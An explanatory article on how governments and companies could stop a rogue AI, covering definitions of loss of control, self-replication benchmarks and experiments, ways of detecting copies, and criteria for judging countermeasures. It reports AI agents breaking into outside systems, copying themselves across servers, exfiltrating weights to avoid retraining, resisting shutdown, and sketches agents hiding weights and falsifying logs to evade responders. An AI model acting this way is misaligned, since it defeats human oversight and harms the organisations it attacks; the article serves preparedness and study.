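# Stopping a rogue AI: which global technical measures could work and how to judge them

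## What is a rogue AI, and what would it mean to stop one?

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that acts in ways its developers and users did not intend and that is outside human control. Most AI safety research aims to prevent such systems from arising. A much smaller literature, most of it from 2025 and 2026, covers what governments and companies could do once one is running. The proposals range from switching off a single server to shutting down the internet and, in the most extreme case, setting off nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics over a wide area.

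*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, an American policy research institute, examines some of the most drastic proposals for stopping a rogue AI. It defines a loss-of-control event as one in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that developers or users did not intend, and a rogue AI as the system responsible. A system must meet both conditions to be rogue. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice departs from its developer's intentions, but it is not rogue because the developer can correct or withdraw it. A program that a criminal gang uses to break into banks may be beyond its developer's reach, but it is not rogue because the gang directs it. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish control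 from alignment. An aligned system pursues the objectives its developers intend, but even a misaligned system can remain under control if the safeguards around it are good enough.

The boundary is less clear when a person deliberately sets an AI loose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes this as a route to loss of control, alongside accidental ones. The motive makes little difference to whoever has to stop the system afterwards, since the person who released it may be no more able to regain control of it than anyone else.

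The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, uses a stricter definition of a loss-of-control scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". Vermeer's definition doesn't require regaining control to be difficult. Suppose a test agent escapes its enclosure, works on outside machines for a day and stops when its developer shuts the servers down. This is a loss-of-control event under Vermeer's definition but not under the safety report's, because regaining control was easy.

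Other definitions set a higher or lower threshold, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes one of each. The previous edition of the safety report required "no clear path to regaining control", whereas the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI requires only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A United Nations scientific panel chose a similarly low threshold in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found no consensus. Aviation, defence and nuclear power didn't help settle the question, because the term has several meanings in those fields too. They worry that officials without a shared definition will raise false alarms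 over small events and miss the early signs of large ones.

The wider definition is better for planning countermeasures, because small events are the ones responders can learn from and because a system that is easy to stop today may be very hard to stop after a week of copying. The stricter definition is useful because it separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible, a distinction on which Gruetzemacher (2026) bases his whole scheme in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. The first kind of case needs a response plan, but no response plan can help with the second, so the only useful work there is done beforehand, to make regaining control possible even if it remains costly.

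Some authors also describe a passive loss of control, in which people hand so many decisions to AI that they can no longer oversee them. No system has escaped in that case, so there is none to find and stop. Measures against a rogue AI address active loss of control, in which the system's own behaviour defeats or evades human oversight.

### What an AI needs in order to run

The core of a present-day AI model is a file of learned numbers called the weights. Producing the weights through training is expensive, but anyone who then has the file and suitable hardware can run a copy. The hardware is mostly specialised chips, which work together in groups to run a large model. "Compute" is the field's term for these chips and the data centres that house them. The chips need electricity. A model can run on an isolated machine, but without a network connection it cannot reach other computers, send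 its weights elsewhere or exchange messages with other copies of itself.

Each of these needs gives people a way to intervene. An owner can delete the weights, an operator can switch off the chips, a power company can cut the supply to a building, and a network provider can cut its connection. Without chips or power, the system stops computing, but the weights stay on the disk and the system can run again as soon as a person or program restarts it. Deleting the weights is final only if no other copy exists, and copying a file is easy. Cutting the network connection leaves the system running where it is.

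Gruetzemacher extends the list from a single machine to an AI that operates worldwide. He names five kinds of infrastructure on which such a system would depend for its survival, roughly in order of the damage that shutting them down would do:

- data centres
- networks
- autonomous robots
- production, meaning the industry that supplies physical goods such as replacement hardware
- power generation and distribution

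Vermeer thinks an AI needs all five to function at global scale, while some of them are enough on their own for survival in one place or region. An AI doesn't need robots and factories to get through the next hour, but it does over months and years, as chips fail, cooling systems leak and parts need replacing. As long as humans do the repairs, a rogue AI depends on people who could refuse, which is why Vermeer mentions the ability to function without human maintainers when he describes an AI that could threaten humanity's existence.

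People depend on most of this infrastructure too. Switching off one data centre interrupts the businesses that use it, while switching off a regional power grid interrupts hospitals and water pumps. Such damage to people and the systems they rely on is the collateral harm of a countermeasure. It increases when responders don't know which machines the AI is using and have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately, a situation Gruetzemacher considers likely. He also acknowledges that his five categories leave out consumer devices, which an AI might spread to and which no authority can switch off.

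*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grew out of that very question, which officials at the British Foreign Office had asked at a meeting about AI. It describes six properties that make a system of any kind hard to switch off:

- It gains power faster than people can react.
- Its growing power, or the harm it is leading to, goes unnoticed.
- It has no single point of failure.
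- People depend on it and resist its removal.
- It has means of defence, which may be weapons, cyberattacks, propaganda or legal protection.
- It replicates or expands.

Enough of any one of them can defeat an attempt to shut the AI down. Several do not require an intelligent opponent. For example, software engineers routinely build redundancy into online services so that they keep running when some of the machines lose power, and an AI that runs on such a service has the same protection.

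### Hindering, containing and removing

Vermeer's options serve up to three aims: to hinder the rogue AI's actions, to stop or slow its spread, and to eradicate it. Gruetzemacher divides the work into containment and neutralisation. Containment stops the AI from spreading or acting freely, and can succeed while the AI still exists. Neutralisation then removes the contained AI so that it does not come back when people lift the restrictions.

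A measure can achieve one aim and fail at the others. Suppose that copies of a rogue AI are running in dozens of data centres, and that governments manage to disable the border gateway protocol (BGP), the system by which networks tell each other which routes lead to which internet addresses. If the AI finds no other path, it cannot send new copies abroad, so its spread stops. The shutdown only partly stops its actions, because the copies can no longer coordinate with each other, but one that is already inside an electricity company's control system can still do damage there. The shutdown does not help remove the AI, because every copy of the weights is intact. Vermeer reaches the same conclusion about this option and adds that the people responsible for eradicating the AI would have to organise their work without the internet.

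If responders restored the connections too early, the rogue AI could start running again. Gruetzemacher illustrates the danger with an AI that splits up its weights before containment and hides the pieces on a large number of consumer devices. It leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and, when reports indicate that the restrictions are ending, reassembles the AI and restarts it. This hypothetical AI would need access to a great many devices in advance, and Gruetzemacher concedes that a model running across them might be impractically slow. Even an unlikely scenario is a problem for responders, however, because they must decide when to reconnect hospitals and banks and cannot easily prove that no such copy exists. The only sure alternatives he sees are to leave some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace the affected network and computing equipment altogether.

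Hindering a rogue AI is the most modest aim, though it can be very useful in an emergency. A system that has lost half its computing power is still out of control, but it may do less harm while people prepare a more thorough response.

### Three cases of increasing severity

In the mildest case, a single agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) misbehaves on servers that its owner controls. It might delete files against instructions or interfere with a command to shut down. The owner knows which machines the agent is using and has full authority over them, so they can stop the program, revoke its passwords and, if necessary, disconnect the building. A kill switch, any mechanism built in advance to stop an AI quickly, is most useful in this case. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes, the lowest of which, Class 0, covers anything up to the disruption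 of one data centre. If no copy has left the premises, shutting down the servers and deleting the weights achieves all three aims at once.

A harder case is a moderately capable system that has left its owner's control but runs on known hardware, such as rented servers at a cloud company. The original developer can no longer switch it off, but the cloud company can, either by its own choice or on a government's order. Gruetzemacher's Class 1 measures for this case include shutting down particular groups of servers or whole cloud regions and disconnecting parts of the network. They work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and he insists that responders check this before relying on them.

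This middle case may also be short-lived. Gruetzemacher describes a brief period in which a highly capable system has gained independence but not yet set up spare copies, so it still depends on identifiable machines. He also doubts that many incidents would involve just two or three data centres; he expects an incident to jump from one facility to a far wider problem. He has no data for this judgement, but if he is right, a moderate measure within hours may achieve more than a severe one the following week.

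Vermeer studies the gravest case, in which the AI is globally distributed or likely to become so, and poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic risk to human well-being and to the continuity of the United States government. Measures such as a worldwide internet shutdown are worth considering only in this case. Gruetzemacher's Class 2, the widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, would probably harm billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. He reserves it for an imminent danger that humanity will lose all power to act. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution. He sets aside localised measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, so his conclusion applies to the gravest case and leaves open how well people could handle the two milder ones.

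Stix and colleagues use a different scale, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. A deviation causes some harm, but less than the economic threshold that American agencies use to identify national-level events. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. A misbehaving agent on its owner's servers would normally be a deviation. Countermeasures against a globally distributed AI are possible only while the loss of control is bounded, because nobody would survive a strict loss of control to carry them out.

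Nobody can say with confidence how likely the gravest case is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it would require an AI with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. The report, published in February 2026, concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind because they could not operate autonomously for long enough or reliably complete key steps of copying themselves. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That phrase describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. The studies mostly pointed towards the risk, but none showed convincingly that its results would hold outside the laboratory. They covered only systems available up to mid-2025,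 which newer ones have since overtaken.

In 2026, AI laboratories' own agents accessed outside systems without permission. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists intrusions by Anthropic's Claude models and by a Google Gemini model, each into three real organisations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hindustan Times reported that the computer scientist Stuart Russell counts this break-in among the "significant loss of control events" already under way. None of these cases came close to the most serious kind, in which an AI has spread across the world's computers and threatens governments or human survival.

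## How widely could a rogue AI spread, and could it be found?

How hard it is to stop a rogue AI depends on how widely it has spread and whether responders can find it. Shutting one down in a single known building could be "trivially easy", as Vermeer told USA Today. If it runs on rented servers in five countries, several companies or governments have to act, preferably at the same time. If nobody knows where it runs, responders must either search for it or accept far more collateral harm. They can't respond until someone discovers that it has escaped.

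### The steps of rogue replication

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, named this scenario in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, November 2024). In it, an AI obtains a copy of its weights outside its developer's control, then acquires money and compute, runs more copies of itself, and resists attempts to shut it down.

Obtaining the weights is a serious obstacle for the most advanced commercial models, whose weights stay on the developer's servers, but not for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) also describes ways a group of agents could grow without moving its own weights. Agents could steal the access keys that customers use to reach a hosted model, or break into other people's machines and install an open-weight model there. They could also recruit AI systems that are already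 running, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that only a shutdown of the whole internet would be guaranteed to stop a rogue agent. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that supplies the model with instructions, memory and tools. Nguyen argues that a harness is small and can switch to another company's model when one connection fails. His claim seems too strong for an agent that relies on hosted models, because each company can close the agent's accounts once someone identifies them. The claim is more plausible if the agent can fall back on an open-weight model running on stolen chips.

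An AI needs much more money to rent machines than to steal them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down and which may have cryptocurrency wallets. Such a wallet would let an agent pay some suppliers without a bank account that a court could freeze.

Crawley and Tanaka offer a simple mathematical model of the growth step. Let N be the number of active AI systems in a rogue population and τ the average time that one attempt to add more systems takes. The population then changes according to

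τ dN/dt = N(κp − μ)

where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of new systems per existing system after a success, and μ is the share of the population lost in the same period to detection, shutdown or exhausted budgets. The population grows only if p is greater than μ/κ. Suppose that it loses a tenth of its members in each period and that a success adds one new system for every two existing ones. Then μ/κ is 0.1/0.5, and attempts must succeed more than 20% of the time.

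If the systems work separately, p is the same for a large population as for a small one. If they cooperate, p can rise with N because they share discoveries and divide the work. There may then be a critical size below which the population dies out and above which it grows rapidly, even if no individual system becomes more capable. Responders could then send a population into decline without finding every copy at once, but they would have to keep removing copies, and the critical size is unknown. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and do not offer it as a forecast. Their equation assumes that suitable machines never run short and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Both assumptions are doubtful, and relaxing either would slow the growth of a large population.

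An AI can achieve the last step, resisting shutdown, just by spreading widely. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), once a self-sustaining population has spread across many organisations' systems, no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere. Laboratory tests of shutdown resistance measure whether a model will subvert a mechanism for switching it off. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists one such test, in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. A widely copied AI could pass a test like that and still survive, because no shutdown command would reach most of its copies.

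### What the tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to test the skills an AI would need to replicate itself. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing time from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at simplified versions of obtaining money and compute, and weaker at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them.

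The Institute thought these models unlikely to succeed in the real world, where an AI would have to complete several steps in sequence without being detected. For example, an AI with a 60% chance of succeeding at each of five independent steps has about an 8% chance of completing all five. An AI that can retry failed steps would do better, although each failure gives people another chance to notice it.

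*SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, tested eight models on its tasks and recorded success in 65% of the model-task pairings. It counts both copying a file on the same machine and the harder, riskier task of copying to a neighbouring machine as forms of replication. Neither benchmark required a model to break into a defended computer and then set up a working copy of itself there.

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, combined the two parts in an experiment reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an agent a single prompt to break into a particular server, extract the login details, and install a full copy of a model and its harness. The agent had to find the security flaw and choose its own method. A run counted as a success when the new copy answered requests.

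| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | itself | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |

The results for the Claude and GPT models measure how well each could break into a machine and install another model. They do not show that these models could escape from their developers, because the models had no access to their own weights. The table also leaves out refusals, which were common for some models. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs. When it did not refuse, it gained full control of the server 64% of the time but produced a working copy only 19% of the time. As in the British results, the later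 stages were harder than the early ones.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland, and then to India, exploiting a different flaw each time. The chain ran without human help for 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. This single demonstration doesn't give a success rate. In repeated trials with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, copies made new copies in 9% of runs at the second machine and 6% at the third.

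The targets were easy because each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and the agents knew which address to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, said in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that the results could look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers with suitable chips and exploitable flaws, which they did not test. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about an AI spreading on its own. The difference may be small for responders, since criminals could lose control of the agents they release.

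An AI that can replicate itself also won't necessarily try to do so unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts, but certain conditions can produce the behaviour. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

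### How much hardware the copies would need

Training a model means running it over an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusting its weights. Developers divide this work among thousands of chips because it would otherwise take many years. Running the finished model requires only enough chips to hold the weights in memory and calculate one answer at a time. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run.

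The hardware a large rogue population needs depends on the number of copies and how many chips each copy uses. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B on one A100, an older data-centre chip that rents for $1–2 an hour. Qwen3.5-122B needed two of the newer H100 chips, which rent for $5–8 an hour for the pair. The weights of the largest open-weight models total about 1 terabyte, according to Barnett. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 13 of them. Because these chips usually come in servers of eight, a realistic minimum is two servers, or 16 chips, at $40–64 an hour.

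The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a simulation that Palisade based on success rates and copying times it had measured. In the simulation, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The simulation had an unlimited supply of weakly defended machines, and Palisade presents the figure as an upper limit.

| Model | Chips per copy | Chips for 13,000 copies | Rent for 13,000 copies per day |
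|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100 | 13,000 | $0.3–0.6 million |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 2 H100s | 26,000 | $1.6–2.5 million |
| 1-terabyte model | 16 H100s | 208,000 | $12–20 million |

On Barnett's figures, the 26,000 chips in the middle row are about as many as a developer might use to train one leading model. A rogue AI would have to obtain them without anyone stopping it, and there is no good estimate of how many it could rent or steal. At the same prices, an AI that earned or stole $1 million a month could rent enough chips to keep roughly 700 to 1,400 copies of the smallest model running, 170 to 270 of the middle one, or 20 to 35 of the largest. Hijacking servers would avoid the rental cost, but Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips.

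A copy in this calculation is one installation of the weights, which can run several agents at once, so there could be many more agents than copies. But very few rogue AIs would need 13,000 installations to do harm. Twenty copies of a highly capable model could be more dangerous than a thousand copies of a weak one.

An AI therefore faces a trade-off, because smaller models fit on more machines but are less capable. This trade-off is easing. Qwen3.5-35B never completed the Palisade test, while its successor of the same size completed it in 13% of runs. That successor and Qwen3.6-27B are both small enough to run on the best consumer graphics cards, by a threshold that Air and colleagues take from the research group Epoch AI. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If that gap holds, anyone will soon be able to download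 a model that can do whatever closed models can do now, without stealing any weights.

### Ways of finding it

Cloud companies have the most direct evidence about rented machines, because they know which account is using which chips and how heavily. Responders who find one suspicious copy can use these records to look for others under the same account. The records are less useful when the AI has used a false identity or taken over a customer's account, because the activity then appears to come from someone with a good reason to rent chips. They also do not cover machines that companies, universities and individuals own.

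Payments can link accounts that look unrelated if the AI pays through a bank or exchange that checks its customers. An AI that steals computing time makes no payment, although the victim may notice a larger bill. Financial records are better at revealing large purchases of hardware. *aml for ai as a verification mechanism* (AML stands for anti-money-laundering) proposes searching records such as public procurement for signs of hidden data centres. This might expose a government or company sheltering a rogue AI in its own facility. It would not detect an AI that had moved into existing machines, and Barnett warns that smuggled chips may not appear in financial or supply records.

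A rogue AI is easiest to detect from network traffic while it is copying itself. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and O'Reilly argues that sending that much data through a company's network after every break-in would be extremely conspicuous. A real incident supports his argument. On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber test. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs had acted without permission against real people and organisations. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

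However, the institute's own security staff monitored the systems its agents ran on, and many owners of vulnerable servers have no such staff. Large transfers are also routine in AI work, and an agent may download published weights from an ordinary model-sharing site, as some did in the Palisade experiment. After the transfer, a copy that mainly exchanges text produces much less traffic. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. They cite figures from the security firm Mandiant showing that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, which leaves time for at least 240 successive rounds of copying. Most attempts might fail, but ordinary detection is still far too slow.

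Electricity use can reveal a large undeclared data centre, but it reveals little about a rogue AI inside a known one, where the chips would be drawing power anyway. A copy running on two chips elsewhere would draw less power than a kettle and would not stand out on an office building's meter.

Authorities could also look for a rogue AI by tracking the chips it could run on. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) grade proposed measures by how close they are to practical use. They give high grades to tracking shipments through manufacturers and inspecting data centres, and low grades to building location checks into chips and monitoring consumer computers. A register of chips would miss smuggled hardware and probably military sites. It would also show only where chips are, so investigators would still have to find out what each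 machine was running. But it would narrow the search and give responders someone to call at each site.

These methods work better together, because an AI that avoids one may expose itself to another. An agent that steals computing time to avoid payments has to break into machines, which creates network traffic and angers their owners. One that rents computing time openly instead leaves account records. But the evidence is split among cloud companies, banks, network operators and governments in different countries, and somebody would have to combine it within hours.

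### Dispersal or scarcity

Some people think a search would start too late to succeed. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI smarter than humans would hide its plans until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed, it could be running in a data centre in an uncooperative state, or as smaller copies on stolen computers. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, told the Guardian that the world was rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that if copies vary, those that are better at escaping detection will outlast the others, as in evolution. The spread could then become harder to reverse even if no copy planned it.

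Scarce hardware could limit how widely a rogue AI spreads. Barnett points out that relatively few large data centres contain the vast majority of the world's AI chips, measured by performance, and that a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. If the operators of those data centres cooperated, they could deny a rogue AI most of the world's computing power without finding every copy. Copies that each needed 16 linked H100s could run in few other places. O'Reilly's point about conspicuous transfers also applies most strongly to the largest models.

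Both sides can be right about the same rogue AI, because scarce chips limit how much it can do, while dispersed copies make it hard to remove the last one. The evidence on chips supports the hope of hindering and partly containing an AI that needs large machines, but gives much less hope of eradicating it. Barnett does not claim otherwise. He thinks containing a catastrophically dangerous model after training might be prohibitively difficult, because governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips, and he would rather prevent its creation.

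How much responders can rely on hardware being scarce depends on the smallest model that could still cause serious harm while people hunted for it. A few dozen companies and governments control most of the places where that model could run if it needs a rack of data-centre chips, but not if it fits on a gaming computer. Barnett expects AI hardware to spread more widely unless governments intervene, and warns that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

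## By what criteria should a countermeasure be judged?

Nearly every measure that could reach a widely copied AI would also damage systems that people need, so responders have to judge both whether a measure would work and whether it would be worth the harm. Vermeer said in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that he took up these questions because people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work or how much trouble they would cause.

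### Vermeer's method

Vermeer included a measure in his study only if it could have global reach and the United States could, at least conceivably, carry it out quickly and alone. He chose three: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools that would attack the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. He left out strikes on power stations and data centres, and attacks with high-powered microwaves, because a brief examination suggested that they would be hard to extend worldwide.

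For each measure, he explains why someone might use it, reviews the evidence on its effects, and lists the assumptions that must hold for it to work. One version of the internet shutdown, for example, targets the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns names such as example.org into numerical internet addresses. The plan is to shut down the root servers at the top of this directory, and it rests on three assumptions:

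- The United States can take control of all 12 organisations that run the root servers.
- The AI needs domain names in order to spread.
- Copies of the root servers' data stored elsewhere will not keep the directory working.

Vermeer doubts that the AI would need domain names, because it could use the numerical addresses directly.

A list of the assumptions a plan depends on shows where the plan is weakest. If a measure needs all its assumptions to hold, it cannot be more likely to work than the least likely of them. For example, if responders see only a 10% chance that the AI needs domain names, a domain-name shutdown has at most a 10% chance of success. Vermeer does not put probabilities on his assumptions, so he can conclude that they would be difficult to meet but can compare the measures only roughly. Such a list can also understate a measure's value, since an AI that can manage without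 domain names might still lose a few hours adapting.

Vermeer's condition of global reach excludes local measures, such as dividing a network into parts that cannot reach each other. His condition of quick, unilateral action excludes anything that requires long negotiations with other countries. He also sets aside attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, because he is studying technical measures. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum essay, describes an AI that flees its developer because it cannot be sure that a more advanced successor would share its goals. Such an AI has something to lose, so a credible threat might influence it.

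Vermeer thinks the measures he excludes are likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy, and excluding them limits his conclusions. A measure that one country can impose on the whole world at short notice has to work on other countries' territory without their help, so it is likely to be drastic. His pessimism about such measures does not carry over to gentler ones that several governments have prepared together. He also recommends coordination and planning before a crisis, partly because he expects unilateral measures to fail. That inference is reasonable, but he does not test whether coordinated measures would do better.

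RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that AI developers prepare containment measures that are "rapid and flexible". A developer's shutdown system would not meet Vermeer's condition of global reach, but it could be the best available measure against an AI still in one building.

### Nine criteria

Vermeer's conditions, and the assumptions he lists for each measure, suggest nine criteria that apply to local and global measures alike.

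| Criterion | What it means |
|---|---|
| Reach | The share of the machines the AI might be using that the measure would affect |
| Speed | The time between the order and the effect |
| Effect on the AI | Whether the measure hinders, contains or removes it |
| Collateral harm | The damage to people and to the systems they depend on |
| Risk of war | The chance that another state mistakes the measure for an attack or retaliates against it |
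| Reversibility | How quickly and completely people can undo the measure |
| Resistance to adaptation | How well the measure works against an AI that expects it and changes its behaviour |
| Testability | Whether anyone can find out if the measure works before an emergency |
| Consent | Whose agreement or cooperation the measure needs |

A measure that does well on one criterion often does badly on another. Vermeer considers building a kill switch into self-spreading programs that would use up a rogue AI's computing resources. The switch would make the measure easier to reverse by letting people remove the programs afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it and use it against the programs. Consent can also conflict with speed, since a government that waits for its allies to agree loses time. Governments can avoid much of this conflict by agreeing in advance on what they would do.

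The easier a countermeasure is to test, the more anyone can know about how well it meets the other criteria. A cloud company can practise shutting down a group of servers and measure how long it takes. But Vermeer argues that the effects of an electromagnetic pulse on real infrastructure are probably unknowable unless someone sets one off. Any estimate of how a pulse would affect the AI is therefore far less reliable than an estimate for the server shutdown, even if the two estimates are the same.

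### Weakening the AI more than the people fighting it

One of Vermeer's assumptions about the electromagnetic pulse is that it must do more harm to the AI's ability to achieve its objectives than to humanity's efforts to survive. The same test is useful for judging any measure. It covers one kind of collateral harm, the loss of things people need to keep responding, such as electricity, communications and computers. In Vermeer's example, a rogue AI that has shielded robots or can restore itself from backups might recover from a pulse while people had lost the equipment they needed to fight it.

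An example with invented numbers shows how a measure can fail this test. Suppose people have a 30% chance of stopping a rogue AI by other means. A drastic measure has a 20% chance of stopping it outright, but if it fails, the damage leaves people only a 5% chance of succeeding later. With the measure, the total chance of success is 20% plus 5% of the remaining 80%, or 24%. That is lower than the 30% chance without it, and the calculation leaves out the harm the measure does to people.

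The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that defenders may need the same resources as the AI. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used AI to defend itself, turning to a Chinese model because American ones refused to analyse the attack due to their safety restrictions. If a countermeasure had cut off all large AI models then, Hugging Face would have lost this tool as well.

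### When is a measure worth its cost?

Under a simple rule that combines several of the criteria, a measure is worth using if p × e × L is greater than C. Here p is the probability that the threat is real, e is the chance that the measure stops it, L is the loss if nobody stops it, and C is the cost of the measure, which people bear whether or not the threat is real. If there are other ways to stop the AI, e is the amount by which the measure increases the total chance of success. In the example above, e is minus 6 percentage points, so the measure would not be worth using even if it were free.

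Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is p × (1 − e) × L, plus the cost C. Acting is better than doing nothing only if

p × e × L > C

This example uses invented numbers to compare two measures against a threat that would cause $1,000 billion of damage. Closing a set of cloud accounts costs $5 billion and has a 10% chance of stopping the AI. Disconnecting the networks of several countries costs $200 billion and has a 60% chance. The table gives the expected benefit of each measure minus its cost.

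| Probability that the threat is real | Closing accounts | Disconnecting networks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | −$170 billion |
| 10% | $5 billion | −$140 billion |
| 30% | $25 billion | −$20 billion |
| 50% | $45 billion | $100 billion |
| 90% | $85 billion | $340 billion |

Closing the accounts is worthwhile once the probability that the threat is real exceeds 5%, and disconnecting the networks is worthwhile once it exceeds 33%. Between 33% and 39%, both are worthwhile, but closing the accounts is the better choice. A measure can therefore pass the rule and still be the wrong one, because a cheaper measure would do more good for its cost.

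#### The cost of waiting

A countermeasure is less likely to succeed the further an AI has spread, and people can take days to notice a problem. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports, based on OpenAI's account, that the company's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July and that OpenAI did not detect this until 19 July. The Los Angeles Times reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. If a countermeasure had depended on OpenAI's own detection, it would have come six days after the attack ended, even if OpenAI could have carried it out in a minute.

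Waiting also has a benefit, because investigators may discover that the threat isn't real. Suppose responders think it is 50% likely to be real and can find out for certain by tomorrow. Disconnecting the networks today has an expected benefit of $100 billion. If they wait, half the time they discover a false alarm and avoid the cost of disconnecting, and half the time they disconnect tomorrow with a lower chance of success. Waiting has an expected benefit of $150 billion if that chance falls from 60% to 50%, but only $50 billion if it falls to 30%. The two choices are equal at 40%, so waiting is better only if tomorrow's chance of success is higher than that. This calculation leaves out any damage the AI does overnight, which would favour acting sooner.

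A weak measure can be valuable because it gives responders time to investigate. If closing the cloud accounts today costs $5 billion and keeps tomorrow's chance of success at 50% instead of 30%, responders can close them and wait. Their expected benefit is $145 billion, more than they would gain by disconnecting the networks immediately.

A capable AI may try to delay a response by making the threat seem less likely than it is. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, describe a hypothetical agent that breaks into a few hundred organisations over several weeks while sending its owner falsified logs. They say one reason milder measures might not work is that people may not agree quickly enough that control has been lost, and they warn that an AI could cause this delay by deceiving those who would order a shutdown. A lack of evidence in an AI's own logs is therefore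 a poor reason to lower p.

#### The cost of a false alarm

If the threat is not real, people bear C and gain nothing. An event in the United States shows how easily officials could act on a false alarm. On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures after regional air traffic control centres had communication problems. Sunnucks reported in *We're still looking at everything* that the agency had introduced a new AI platform at 22 regional centres three days earlier. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or an AI-related cause, but that the government was "not ruling out anything".

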